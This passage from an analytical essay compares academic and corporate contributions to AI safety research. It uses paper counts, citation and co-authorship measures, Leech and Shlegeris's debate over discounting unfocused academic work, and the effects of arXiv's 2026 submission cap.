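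Dividing all the unclassified preprints in the same proportions gives 64% academic, 28% mixed and 9% company work. If the 804 safety papers followed this pattern, about 512 would come from academics alone, 222 from mixed teams and 70 from companies alone. The real academic share could well be higher, because the census has already moved papers with links to the best-known AI companies into the 150. It could also be lower, since the preprints cover all of AI and the sample of 50 is small, but academics probably wrote most of the 804.

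### Counting citations

Counting papers gives a forgotten paper the same weight as one that changed the field. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) also looks at how often other researchers cited each paper. It compares six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington) with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The data cover generative AI research from January 2020 to March 2025. The paper defines safety and reliability work broadly, including studies of bias and policy.

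The comparison used fractional authorship, which divides credit for a paper among its authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half of the paper and half of its citations.

| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, each counted in full | 795 | 383 |
| Safety papers, by share of authors | 438 | 255 |
| Safety as a share of all their generative AI papers | 12% | 17% |
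| Average citations per generative AI paper | 22 | 78 |

The universities published more safety papers on either count. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety work than any of the universities. The true gap is even larger, because the data omit the citations for an OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback. That paper had about 13,000 citations, more than the 9,705 for all of Berkeley's generative AI research in the study.

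The third row comes closest to Olson and Zeckhauser's test because it shows the share of its own output that each group devotes to safety. The companies devote a larger share, as the theory would predict if they are the "large" members, but the difference is small. A company's research on making a chatbot follow instructions also counts as safety, even when the main purpose is to sell the chatbot.

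The study leaves out a great deal of academic work. Its keyword search requires terms such as "language model" or "transformer", and it covers no university outside the United States. It could not have included the off-switch game or Cohen and colleagues' certified classifiers, which came out before 2020, or CyberGym, which came out after March 2025. Northeastern, which runs NDIF, isn't one of the six universities. The study also includes research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but did no similar search of university websites. The companies' lead over individual universities is too large for these problems to explain, but the study can't show how companies compare with universities as a whole.

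Citations also measure attention more directly than they measure safety. Researchers often cite a company's paper because they use the model it describes. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes earlier research in which AI papers involving companies scored higher than others on several citation measures, so companies' lead in citations isn't specific to safety. Citation counts largely miss some important uses. For instance, developers report Cybench results in system cards, which Strauss and colleagues excluded from their collection of papers.

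### Counting collaborations

Universities do best in comparisons that measure who works with whom. *What holds AI safety together?*, by social science PhD students at Columbia University, maps co-authorship in 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

The students drew a link between two institutions whenever their researchers wrote a paper together. The strength of the link is

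ln(1 + authors from the first × authors from the second)

A paper with five authors from each of two institutions gives a link of ln 26 = 3.3 between them, and one with nine and one gives ln 10 = 2.3. These links determine each institution's eigenvector centrality, which is high when it has strong links to others that are themselves well connected. Elite universities ranked highest. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had published the most papers but ranked much lower, because their researchers mostly wrote with colleagues at the same company.

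This is good evidence that universities connect the field, but weak evidence of how much they contribute. A paper whose ten authors all work at Anthropic can't raise Anthropic's centrality, however important the paper is, because it creates no link to anyone else. A professor can create a link by adding one paragraph to another group's paper.

Readers raised other problems with the study. The students chose the papers by hand, starting from landmark papers and reading lists, to represent what practitioners consider the core of the field. One critic noted that the mentoring programme MATS had contributed to about 185 papers, almost as many as the whole sample. Such programmes borrow mentors from companies and universities, and their participants may list the university where they study as their affiliation. The students acknowledged that this could make universities look more central than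 they are, and planned to compare their results with a larger, less selective collection.

### Leech and Shlegeris on academic work

All these measures depend on which work is counted as safety research. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, argued that the usual counts were too narrow. They covered groups close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, but left out academics whose work on other problems might also help people keep control of very advanced AI.

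Leech estimated the relevant share of academic AI research as

relevant share = C × CS × SL + S × SL

C is the share of research that aims to make AI more capable, and S is the share that aims to make current systems safe. CS is the fraction of capabilities research that also helps with current safety. SL is the fraction of current safety research that will also help control advanced AI.

Suppose, only for illustration, that C is 90%, S is 5%, CS is 5% and SL is 10%. The relevant share is then 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.95%. Leech put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000. If the number is 90,000, that share is 855 people.

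Leech then discounted this work by 80%, because the researchers were not trying to solve the problem. That leaves the equivalent of 171 dedicated researchers. Leech counted 94 people who had posted since late 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on the problem, and knew of 37 people who worked on the problem full time. Even a small part of academia can therefore contribute as much as a small dedicated field.

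SL is the weak point because it multiplies both terms. If only 1% of current safety research carries over to advanced AI, the 171 falls to 17. Leech acknowledged that the relevance would be close to zero if the two kinds of problem turned out to be separate, and expressed little confidence in the specific estimates.

Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, replied that Leech might be roughly right, and put about 30% weight on that view. But Shlegeris thought the core problems needed focused attention and that people trying to do something else would seldom solve them. Shlegeris estimated that the groups close to effective altruism did about 70% of the work, weighted by value, which implied a discount much larger than 80%.

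Shlegeris also used Leech's examples as evidence against the argument. Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from about two decades, such as inverse reinforcement learning (a way to infer goals from behaviour), and had then named two contributions from the dedicated groups in 2019 alone that seemed more significant. Leech replied that the nine were just ones that had come to mind, which is a fair answer about quantity but doesn't address significance.

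The two were comparing dedicated groups, some of them at universities, with other contributors. Leech guessed that about a third of the dedicated groups' work took place at universities, but counted it only under those groups to avoid counting it twice. CHAI, for example, was not part of Leech's academic total. If that third was as valuable as the rest, it made up about 23 of the 70 percentage points that Shlegeris gave the dedicated groups. Most of the other 30 points would also be academic, so universities would get roughly half of the total even on Shlegeris's figures.

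Another commenter expected unfocused academic work to help less and less unless alignment became a focus of the field. It has since come much closer to being one. Safety papers rose from 0.7% of papers at the three conferences in 2020 to 8.3% in 2026, the kind of growth Leech had predicted. Many of the authors now describe safety as their subject, so a discount meant for people working on something else may be too harsh for them.

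The choice of topics partly supports Shlegeris's side. Of the 2,328 papers in the census, 657 are about interpretability and 457 about alignment training. Only 34 are about scheming and deception, and 9 about control, which means keeping a model from causing harm even if it is trying to. Someone who considers scheming, deception and control the central problems would still give much less weight to most of the other papers.

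### What the discount does to the 2026 papers

The 2026 census shows how much depends on this judgement. Treat the 150 papers with a connection to a safety organisation or funder as fully relevant, and apply a relevance discount *d* to the other 804. If universities wrote all 804, their contribution would equal that of the 150 when

804 × (1 − *d*) = 150

which gives a discount of about 81%, almost exactly the one Leech chose. For the 804 to supply only 30% of the total, as in Shlegeris's estimate, the discount would have to be 92%.

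The second column below shows the universities' share of the total if they wrote all 804 papers and none of the 150. The third uses the rough estimate that academics alone wrote 512 of the 804. The last column also assumes that a third of the 150 came from universities, following Leech's guess about 2020.

| Discount on the 804 | Universities wrote all 804 | Universities wrote 512 | Universities wrote 512 and a third of the 150 |
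|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 54% | 59% |
| 50% | 73% | 46% | 55% |
| 80% | 52% | 33% | 49% |
| 90% | 35% | 22% | 44% |
| 95% | 21% | 13% | 40% |

In the second column, raising the discount from 80% to 95% cuts the universities' share from about half to about a fifth. Reasonable people disagree about the discount by at least that much, so this calculation can't show whether academia contributes more than the dedicated groups.

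The last column changes much less, because the university work among the 150 keeps its full value. At a 95% discount, crediting universities with a third of the 150 triples their share. People who take "academic" to mean "not connected to a safety organisation" therefore undercount universities most when they consider unfocused work nearly worthless. The figure of a third is only a guess, and checking who led each of the 150 papers would be worth a few days' work.

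A single discount is also too crude. Mixed-purpose work such as DPO might deserve a moderate discount, and a paper about attacks on image classifiers might deserve a heavy one. The 150 shouldn't all count in full either, since a grant from a safety funder doesn't guarantee that a paper is useful.

### Why papers are a poor unit

Even with a perfect discount, the number of papers would be an unreliable measure of contributions, because one paper can represent a few weeks of one student's work or, like Cybench, the work of 27 people.

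Mentoring programmes make it hard to decide which organisation should get credit for a paper. If a PhD student at Oxford spends a summer at MATS with a mentor from Google DeepMind and writes a paper, the census credits it to MATS, even if the programme appears only in the acknowledgments. A map of co-authorship would link Oxford and Google DeepMind, and a count of every listed affiliation would credit both in full. The choice of method affects the rankings. When the census credited each paper to the organisation that seemed to have led it, MATS came first with 48 papers and Google DeepMind had 42. Counting every affiliation instead gave Google DeepMind 107.

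Companies also do safety work that they never publish, such as building monitoring systems for their products. Strauss and colleagues found signs that many institutions published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They also cite press reports that Google DeepMind was holding back research for competitive reasons. Paper counts therefore probably understate what companies do. But unpublished work mainly protects the users of one company's products, while other developers can build on published results.

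Comparisons of contributions also miss the training that universities provide. When a company hires a new PhD, all of that person's later papers count for the company. Leech considered the supply of senior researchers who can guide students one of academia's main advantages, though Shlegeris doubted that most academic supervisors had useful things to say about safety.

Writing a paper is also getting easier. On October 1, 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), calls the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more thin papers on narrow subjects. Submissions rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

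The cap applies to each submitter, so a laboratory with ten students could still post 20 papers a month, while a researcher working alone could post only two. Counts of preprints from before and after October 2026 will therefore be hard to compare. If AI agents make publishable experiments as cheap as the ones Chen and colleagues ran, a high paper count will also be weaker evidence that a group has done much research.
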